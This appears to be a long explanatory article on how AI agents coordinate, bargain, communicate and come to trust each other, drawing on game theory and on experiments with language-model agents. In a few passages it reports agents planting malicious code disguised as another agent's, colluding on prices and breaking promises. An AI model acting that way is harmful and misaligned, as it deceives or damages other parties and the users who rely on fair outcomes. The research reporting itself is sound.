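Identical names are easier to avoid. If each of the 18 agents had added a four-digit number from a random-number generator to its branch name, the chance of at least two names matching would have been about 1.5 per cent. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, though it notes that this depends on their instructions and on the model's willingness to collaborate.

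## Why do agents clash when several good outcomes are available?

Agents clash when each pursues a different good outcome and their choices are incompatible. In the cases below, agents need to make matching choices and fail to, whereas the 18 agents that picked the same branch name needed to choose differently. Game theorists call the problem of matching choices the equilibrium selection problem. A game has several equilibria, and the players have to end up in the same one. This is much easier if the players don't care which one.

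### Choosing a side and dividing a resource

Suppose two cars, A and B, meet on a narrow road. Each can keep to its own left or its own right:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both equilibria are equally good and equally risky, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours one over the other. Drivers instead rely on a convention, a rule that each follows because the others do.

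Now suppose that agents A and B share a server and have to divide a night's computing time. Plan X puts A's jobs first, and plan Y puts B's first. If they follow different plans, their jobs collide and neither finishes:

| | B follows X | B follows Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A follows Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls a game like this a bargaining problem, because it has several equilibria on the Pareto frontier and the players disagree about which is best. Each agent would rather accept its second choice than fail, but if both hold out for their first choice, both get nothing. The game also has an equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random and picks its own plan with 60 per cent probability. They choose the same plan in 48 per cent of cases and earn 1.2 each on average,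 less than either would get by accepting the other's plan.

### Two driving conventions

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues tested a clash of conventions between two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model, each trained further on driving examples. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each road scene in words, and the two copies chose their actions. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while models without the extra training failed in only 2.

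The training examples taught the agents conflicting rules, so the result doesn't show how often agents from different developers would disagree. But it does show that two agents can do worse together after each has learned a good local rule. Current models are far more capable and might work out which country they are in, but if the scene contained no clue to that, they would still need a way to discover the other driver's rule.

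### Coordinating with a stranger

Zero-shot coordination means that agents work well together without having trained with each other or agreed on anything specific beforehand. Developers usually train cooperating agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and this tends to produce private conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without talking, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can single out without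 having trained together, because the other nine are interchangeable.

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, leads agents to that lever:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing of substance. Here, the nine equal levers can swap names.
2. Before each practice game, the program relabels the levers at random, separately for each agent.
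3. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now finds that its partner's lever 3 is usually a different one, so the habit earns only 0.11 on average.
4. The 0.9 lever is recognisable under every relabelling, so both agents can find it and earn 0.9.

Self-play looks for the pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) that maximises the expected reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after relabelling by φ.

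Hu and colleagues then tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. The colours are interchangeable, so the program relabelled them. The table shows average scores out of 25. The "extra task" was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training | With its training partner | With agents from other runs |
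|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents failed with partners they had not trained with because they had invented incompatible codes. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play the second.

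Twenty members of a board-game club also played one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. Yet the self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same training, not far below the 22.07 in the table. So agents that coordinate well with independently trained agents may still do badly with people.

### The limits of other-play

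The method requires the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) call this its big drawback in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Listing the symmetries is easy for card colours but would be much harder for a shared codebase.

Even with a complete list, agents' strategies may not match. Hu and colleagues had argued that other-play was optimal, but their proof assumed that it has only one best solution. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that it can have several incompatible ones. This may explain why the second row of the Hanabi table still has a gap of more than 8 points. They proved that a shared tie-breaking rule would make the method optimal, but they also pointed out that zero-shot coordination is supposed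 to work without arbitrary rules agreed in advance.

Other-play also stops agents from choosing for bad reasons without giving them good ones. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to pick the same card out of five that differed only in colour and position. Relabelling prevents the agents from using either feature, which leaves them no basis for choosing. The researchers then let each agent see which card its partner was attending to during the seven steps before the decision. This raised scores with strangers above those of competing methods in this game and two harder ones, because the agents could exchange information during play, a bit like people who follow each other's gaze.

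Researchers still use other-play in 2026, but it no longer gives the best results in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues did better with ordinary self-play and an unusually large bonus for keeping choices random, which discourages agents from committing to one of several equal options. They proved that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, but that strategy can be extremely poor, as it was in Yokai, a newer benchmark.

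Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) also used Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, to test whether other-play still works when agents are trained with different code. They trained agents with 22 variants of the code and discarded the 11 whose agents played badly even with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining variants scored 4.85 on average with agents from a different variant and 4.89 with agents from the same one. This is encouraging for developers who write their own versions, although a single team made all the variants.

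*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends other-play to games in which the agents' rewards differ. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) write that coordination with people remains a significant open challenge.

### Conventions that seem natural

Other-play is designed to ignore names, but people often use names to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to the same landmark. Schelling called such options focal points. Language models read descriptions of their tasks, so they could also use focal points if the same options stand out to all of them.

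Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.) If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, signalling is better than removing the wall when

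10p − 10(1 − p) > 5,

or p > 3/4. Without a shared convention p is only about 1/2, so Alice should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each treated an arbitrary code as the obvious one. Gemini always used "on" to mean cat. In one episode it noted there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but signalled anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural that "on" meant dog.

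GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. It switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal.

When models wrote programs to play the game, many paired the options in order. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Translation can also reverse the order, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically.

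Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short instruction to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. The agents now consistently removed the wall. The instruction lowered failure rates in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

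In these games, both players want the same result. A and B want different results when they divide the server's time, but in the version above they could toss a coin to choose between the plans. This would give each an expected payoff of 2.5 and be acceptable under any impartial standard.

Suppose instead that A makes better use of the server. Plan X now gives A and B payoffs of 4 and 1, while plan Y gives them 2 each. Mismatched plans still give both nothing. Three common standards of fairness recommend three different solutions:

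| Standard | Plan X (4, 1) | Plan Y (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Most for the worse-off agent | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Highest product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers train agents on conflicting standards like these. If A is trained to maximise the total and B to seek equality, then A follows X while B follows Y, and both get nothing even though neither is trying to cheat.

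An agent may still conclude that the other is cheating. In one of Stastny's experiments, a red and a blue agent collected coins on a grid. Collecting only the coins that required both agents gave the highest total reward, but one agent gained more from them than the other. A standard that also values equality allows the disadvantaged agent to sometimes take a coin of its own colour. The agents treated some actions that followed an impartial standard as defection and punished them by minimising the other agent's reward.

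The researchers scored each pair on a scale from 0, for complete breakdown, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the standards. Pairs that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs that both valued equality scored 0.95. A pair with clashing standards scored only 0.12, but 0.92 when the agents swapped standards. This is probably because conflict starts only when the disadvantaged agent expects equality. If that agent cares only about the total, it leaves the extra coins alone, so its partner has no reason to punish it.

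Occasional forgiveness can end a feud that began with a slip, but it wouldn't settle this dispute, because the agent acted on purpose and will do the same again. Stastny and colleagues instead built agents that accept more than one standard. Before punishing, such an agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard and, if so, chooses again from its own list. Making one agent in the worst pair flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

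The drawback is that an inflexible partner can exploit this. Suppose that two flexible agents toss a coin between the server plans, and that a flexible agent gives in to a stubborn one:

| | B is flexible | B insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on X** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents are in a game of chicken. Each gains by insisting on its demand if the other gives in, but both get nothing if both insist. The danger is greatest if neither can withdraw its demand.

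### What communication can settle

Two drivers who can talk can coordinate easily if one announces "left" and the other follows. Hammond and colleagues note that when both want the same thing, the first has no reason to lie and the second has no reason to deviate. The drivers only need a message that both understand in the same way and enough time to exchange it, but in an emergency they may not have that time.

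An announcement is less decisive when the agents divide the server's time. If A announces plan X and B believes it, B should follow, since getting 1 is better than getting nothing. But B would rather announce plan Y first, or act as if A's message never arrived, so the agents compete over whose announcement counts.

Talking still helps, because the agents can arrange a coin toss and explain that they are following different standards, not cheating. But they also have to agree on the odds. If they choose plan X with probability p, A expects 2 + 2p and B expects 2 − p, so any change in p helps one and hurts the other. B could also misreport its payoffs. If B claimed that plan Y was worth 4 to it, Y's total would appear to be 6, and an agent that maximises the total would switch to Y.

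Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on agents' payoffs that applies even when the agents can communicate. Suppose each agent sticks to an equilibrium strategy that supports its preferred plan, so the other agent's best reply is to go along with it. A would earn 2 by going along with B's strategy, so it can't earn more than 2 by sticking to its own. Likewise, B can't earn more than 1. Either plan would give both agents at least these amounts and one of them more. To do better, at least one agent has to be willing to adapt, but a stubborn partner can exploit that willingness.

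## When should an agent believe what another agent tells it?

An agent should believe a message when the sender would have no reason to send it if it were false, or when other evidence supports it. The two drivers on a narrow road meet the first condition, since neither has a reason to lie. Their announcements are cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly change what either side gets. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter, because they can change what the listener does and therefore what both sides get.

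### When interests partly agree

Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer can believe what she says about it if she would hate a job that doesn't suit her, but learns nothing from her claim if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability.

Between these extremes, vague messages can be more credible than precise ones, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose agent B needs between 0 and 100 gigabytes of memory, with every amount equally likely, and agent A decides how much B gets. A wants to give B exactly what it needs, but B wants 10 gigabytes more than that. If A believed exact figures, B would add 10 to its true need. If A then subtracted 10 to correct for this, B would add 20.

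Now suppose B can say only "a little" (under 30 gigabytes) or "a lot", and A responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If B needs 25, it would like 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "a little". It could exaggerate only by saying "a lot", which would get it far more than it wants. If B wanted 25 gigabytes more than it needed, even this scheme would fail, and A would learn nothing from any message.

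Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores all messages, so the speaker gains nothing by sending informative ones. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from a message's usual meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Aumann's objection

Suppose that in the stag hunt, A tells B, "I will cooperate." If A means it, A wants B to cooperate too. If A intends to defect, it still wants B to cooperate, because defecting earns 3 against a cooperator and only 2 against another defector. A would send the same message in either case, so B learns nothing from it about what A will do. The game theorist Robert Aumann published this objection in 1990, and it helped persuade Harsanyi to abandon payoff dominance.

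Joseph Farrell had already replied to this objection in 1988, arguing that the order of decisions matters. If A has already decided to defect when it speaks, the objection is compelling. If A speaks before deciding and expects B to believe its promise to cooperate, A does best by keeping the promise, since mutual cooperation earns it 4 and defecting earns only 3. This is true even though a dishonest agent would make the same promise.

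Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both views on students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in most versions one player in each pair could send a written message about what he or she intended to do:

| Version | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs that both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
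| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

In the second version, senders kept 94 per cent of their promises. The three sets of payoffs required a level of trust between two-thirds and seven-eighths, so receivers were right to believe a promise. A general habit of honesty can't explain this, because senders in the prisoner's dilemma kept only about one promise in ten. The results also supported Farrell's point about order, though groups varied widely when the choice came first. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, and two were soon defecting almost every time.

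*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports results closer to Aumann's prediction. In its experiment, both players announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. In one game, a defector earned 800 points whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to lie. When both players announced cooperation, both kept their word in 93 per cent of cases. In another game, a defector earned 900 points against a cooperator but 700 against another defector, which gave a defector a reason to lie, and both kept their word in only 25 per cent of such cases. Messages still raised mutual cooperation in that game from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, but they also raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated from 27 to 47 per cent.

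The second game also required more trust (87.5 per cent instead of 80), which may explain part of the difference. But when Charness used the same payoffs and let only one player send messages, 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. So whether promises work must depend on the number of speakers, the medium or the people taking part, as well as the payoffs.

This makes it risky to assume that language-model agents will treat promises as people do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that its agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by round 3. But agents without one also colluded, by matching prices on a public listings board, so the high prices may not have depended on the messages. Agents may also break their word without meaning to deceive, as the GPT-5.2 agents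 did at the philosophers' table.

### How talk can prevent an arms race

Aumann's objection seems just as strong in the model of arming out of fear, where each agent wants the other to be unarmed whether or not it plans to arm itself. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which free messages prevent nearly all arming if hostile agents are rare enough.

Suppose an agent loses 10 if it is unarmed when its rival is armed, and gains 0.01 if it is armed when its rival is not. Arming also lowers its payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Only one agent in 500 is hostile, but without messages everyone arms. Now suppose both agents say "hawk" or "dove" before choosing whether to arm.

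The obvious scheme, in which agents inclined to arm say "hawk" and the rest say "dove", fails. Hearing "hawk" would make the other agent arm, so an agent inclined to arm would rather say "dove". In the scheme that works, only agents in the middle say "hawk":

| Type | Cost of arming | Share | Message | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.19 | 3.9% | Dove | To catch others unarmed |
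| Fairly tough | 0.19 to 0.43 | 4.7% | Hawk | To know what the other will do |
| Normal | Above 0.43 | 91.4% | Dove | To stay at peace with other normal agents |

If both agents say "hawk", neither arms, because each has revealed that it isn't hostile. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal agents stay unarmed and very tough ones arm.

Fairly tough agents have a reason to say "hawk". An agent with a cost of 0.3 loses 0.286 on average by doing so, compared with 0.291 if it says "dove" and arms, and 0.403 if it says "dove" and trusts other doves.

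Their announcements also stop fear from spreading. After two "dove" messages, the chance that the other agent is very tough is 3.9/(3.9 + 91.4), or 4.1 per cent. At that risk, arming is worthwhile only for an agent with a cost below about 0.42. The normal agents all have higher costs, and the agents with costs just below theirs, through whom the fear would have spread, have already said "hawk".

How well this works depends on how rare hostile agents are:

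| Gain from arming against an unarmed rival | Hostile agents | Neither arms, without messages | Neither arms, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0% | 84% |
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 0% | 94.5% |

With these costs, the scheme breaks down once more than about 3.7 per cent of agents are hostile. A normal agent also meets a very tough one 3.9 per cent of the time, and loses 10 when it does. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can prevent some arming only if hostile agents sometimes get away with arming against peaceful ones, because hostile agents would never reveal themselves voluntarily.

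Talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where every agent is hostile in this sense, or when the danger comes from false alarms rather than doubts about what the other side wants. Even when the scheme is possible, agents may ignore all messages or settle into a worse version, in which half of all agents say "hawk" and peace holds only about half the time. Software agents would therefore need to agree on what "hawk" implies, and its meaning here isn't the natural one.

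### Provocation by a third party

Messages from an outsider can have the opposite effect. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants A to arm and B to stay unarmed. Everyone knows what the extremist wants, and the extremist also knows A's cost of arming. The extremist can only make a public statement. Their real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

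Take the earlier case in which a successful attack gains 1, being caught unarmed costs 10, and costs range from 0 to 12. Without the extremist, each agent arms if its cost is below 4. With the extremist, there is an equilibrium that works like this:

1. The extremist provokes only if A's cost is between 6.0 and 8.5. These are agents that would otherwise stay unarmed but will arm if they expect B to.
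2. After a provocation, B arms with 83 per cent probability. A expects this, so it arms too.
3. If the extremist stays silent, B learns that A isn't in the middle group, which makes it more likely that A was going to arm anyway. B now arms if its cost is below 6.7, and A if its cost is below 6.0.

The extremist does harm even by staying silent. The chance that neither agent arms falls from 44 to 13 per cent. A and B would both be better off ignoring the extremist, but neither can safely do so alone, because each expects the other to react.

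This extremist never has to deceive anyone. The agents in the shared-backend experiment used a cruder method, disguising malicious code as another agent's. Tracing the code to its real author would expose the disguise, but it wouldn't stop a provocation whose author everyone already knows.

Provocation works in this model because fear makes both sides more aggressive. In a game like chicken, where each side backs down if it expects an attack, a hawkish extremist has no influence, but a pacifist does. A peace rally in A's country makes B bolder, so A backs down.

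### Reassurance that costs something

A gesture can be more convincing than a promise if a trustworthy agent would make the gesture and an exploiter wouldn't. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

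For example, suppose half of the agents in a stag hunt are exploiters, which get only 2.5 from mutual cooperation and therefore always defect. Their other payoffs are the usual ones. A trustworthy agent cooperates only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that its partner will too, so without further evidence everyone defects and gets 2.

Now let both agents decide at the same time whether to make a gesture that costs 0.75, such as giving up some of their computing time. Trustworthy agents make the gesture, and cooperate only if the other agent made it too. The table shows what an agent gets by making the gesture:

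| | Trustworthy agent | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| If the other agent is trustworthy | 4 | 3 |
| If the other agent is an exploiter | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Average after paying for the gesture** | **2.25** | **1.75** |
| Payoff without the gesture | 2 | 2 |

The gesture is worth making for a trustworthy agent but not for an exploiter, so an agent that sees it can safely cooperate. Giving up any amount of payoff between 0.5 and 1 would work. If the amount were smaller, exploiters would gain by copying the gesture, and if it were larger, no agent would make it.

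The example depends on trustworthy agents gaining more from being trusted than exploiters do. Winning a trustworthy partner's confidence raises a trustworthy agent's payoff by 2 (from 2 to 4), but an exploiter's by only 1 (from 2 to 3). If an exploiter could get 5 by catching its partner off guard, it would gain 3, and it would make any gesture that a trustworthy agent would. The gesture would then have to hurt exploiters in particular, such as giving up the access rights that an attack requires.

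A reassuring gesture can also be useful without being conclusive. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, peaceful players send one only after they have seen what looked like an attack. Hostile players copy the gesture just often enough to leave the receiver barely willing to trust it.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

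When AI agents made truces over the shared backend, many removed their malicious programs as they apologised. The removal is better evidence than an apology alone, because the other agents could check it. But an agent that had kept a copy would have given up little by removing its program.

### One liar among four sources

Asking why a sender wants to be believed helps only if the listener has some idea of the sender's motives. Otherwise, the listener has to compare what different sources report. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. However, the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report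 would eventually contradict an honest one.

The researchers compared the models with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the route task fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

### Groups that overlook the decisive fact

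In a second experiment, the agents needed to be more receptive. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual members knew favoured the better one. For example, all four might know the same three points in favour of X, while each also knows a different point in favour of Y. Each member then sees three points for X and one for Y, although the group together knows four points for Y.

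Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. The better option won a majority in about 85 per cent of the Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17 to 36 per cent of the groups running other models. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the groups had trouble pooling their information. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, groups whose members voted by coin toss would have chosen the better option 31 per cent of the time. Most of the other models' groups therefore did about as well as chance or worse, as one would expect if they followed the misleading evidence they shared.

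The success rates don't show where the discussions went wrong. Members may have kept their private facts to themselves, mentioned them without arguing that they mattered, or given too little weight to facts they heard from others. Research on human groups has found that people often fail to volunteer such facts, or stop raising them once a consensus has formed. Trusting each other more would help only if someone had mentioned the fact.

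### Why more suspicion isn't the answer

Making an agent more suspicious of everyone would protect it from the lying scout, but it would also make it more likely to dismiss a colleague who knows the decisive fact. Suppose a listener is 75 per cent sure that X is the right choice, and one agent reports a fact that would prove Y right. Let r be the probability that the report is true, and assume that a false report is no evidence either way. The probability that Y is right is then

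r + 0.25(1 − r),

which is above 1/2 when r is above 1/3. A listener that uses the same r for everyone will believe both the liar and the honest witness if r is above 1/3, and neither of them if it is below.

To tell a liar from an honest witness, the listener must base its trust on the source and the evidence. It could trust each source until others contradict that source on a matter of fact, as in Anthropic's policy of excluding the liar. The honest witness would pass this test, because its fact conflicts with the group's conclusion but not with anything the others have observed. Anthropic compares such conditional trust to the way courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. A careful liar could still evade the rule by lying only about things nobody else can check.

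## Which rules of interaction make it rational to trust a stranger?

Trusting a stranger is rational when the rules make betrayal impossible or leave the stranger worse off if it betrays you. Researchers call a rule that does this without changing what the agents want a cooperation mechanism. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares four of them: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one on A and B's shared server. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

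### Repetition

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that A and B play another. Both use grim trigger, so a single defection ends their cooperation for good. If A keeps cooperating, it expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

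At δ = 0.8, an agent expects 10 from cooperating and 7 from cheating.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they knew it was round ten, nothing would deter them from defecting in that round. They would then defect in round ten whatever happened earlier, so nothing would deter them in round nine either, and so on back to round one.

Repetition doesn't remove the need for trust, because B may be an agent that always defects. If B either always defects or plays grim trigger, A is in a stag hunt and should start by cooperating if the probability that B plays grim trigger is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 100 per cent at δ = 0.5, 25 per cent at 0.8 and 11 per cent at 0.9. If the future is long enough, A can reasonably start by cooperating with a stranger that will probably defect. A also has to see B's moves correctly or use a more forgiving strategy than grim trigger.

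### Reputation

Agents that never meet twice can still deter cheating if each can see how its new partner treated earlier partners. The calculation is the same as before, except that strangers do the punishing. This creates a problem that doesn't arise when the same two agents meet repeatedly, because an agent that punishes a cheat also gets a defection on its own record.

Suppose A has a clean record and meets C, which has cheated others. A expects four more rounds on average, all with reputable partners, and a bad record is permanent. A's expected total depends on what those partners can see:

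| | A defects against C | A cooperates with C |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners see only A's own moves** | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 | 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |
| **Partners also see C's record** | 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 | 0 + 4 × 2 = 8 |

If partners see only A's moves, A does better by letting C exploit it than by punishing C, because defecting would damage A's own record. If everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes C. Agents can solve this problem if they have higher-order information, meaning the records of an agent's past partners and of their partners in turn. They can then follow the Standing norm, under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against an agent in good standing. This lets A punish C without losing its own good standing.

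### Mediation

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. Everyone knows its rule in advance:

- If both agents delegate, cooperate on behalf of both.
- If only one agent delegates, defect on its behalf.

A's payoffs are then:

| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
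| **A defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. A therefore has to trust only the mediator, not B. On the shared server, the operating system could act as the mediator if both agents handed over their power to shut down processes.

The mediator charges nothing here. If it charged 0.1, and B would defect if it didn't delegate, A should delegate only if the chance that B delegates is at least 10 per cent.

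### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs by making agents pay each other for certain actions. Suppose A and B agree that whoever defects pays the other 2:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would be enough. If both cooperate, neither pays. Signing is also safe, because the contract takes effect only if both sign.

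The agents still have to trust whoever enforces the contract. If a defector pays only with probability q, the payment must exceed 1/q, so a penalty collected one time in four must exceed 4.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that agents play once and in which some outcome is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria, so that the players have compatible interests in the sense used earlier. In such a game, each mechanism lets rational players reach the payoffs of the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

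The equilibrium is subgame perfect, so the players would want to carry out their threats if they ever had to. The proof for reputation requires the higher-order version. If partners see only an agent's own record, cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, as with A and C.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else defects and rejects every contract, an agent gains nothing by doing otherwise. So all four mechanisms make cooperation possible among selfish agents, but they don't guarantee that the agents will reach it.

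### Six models under the same rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models find it, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without written reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, and played with every other model and with itself. Together they made over 50,000 decisions.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three games. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is then divided equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price takes 2 from the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

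Under repetition and reputation, there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and players saw the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each player proposed a mediator or contract, and the players voted for one.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate. The scores for single games are calculated from the published payoffs.

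| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, higher-order | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

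Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts did better than mediation mostly because of the public goods game, and the two were close in the other three games.

Contracts can also hurt individual models, which the average hides. They move points between players, so a model can sign one that is bad for it. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than universal cooperation would have earned it, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude's average was below what it would have got if everyone had defected, though its score varied greatly between repetitions.

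The ranking nearly reverses in the stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. Models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition, and 4.96 when they could see a partner's own record. In a stag hunt, an agent only needs reassurance that its partner will cooperate, and a good record provides that. A contract adds payments, a complication that weaker models handled badly. If agents fight out of fear rather than temptation, a visible record may therefore help more than a contract.

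### What happens when better-paid models spread

Users may switch from models that earn little to those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a standard way to simulate evolution. All six models began with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps a model's share grew if it earned more than the others.

The average score rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated, died out. The method can't be applied to reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a series of partners.

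The scores in this simulation rose because models that used a mechanism badly lost share to those that used it well, not because any model learned. In a real market, that transition would hurt the users of the losing models.

### Why equivalent mechanisms gave different results

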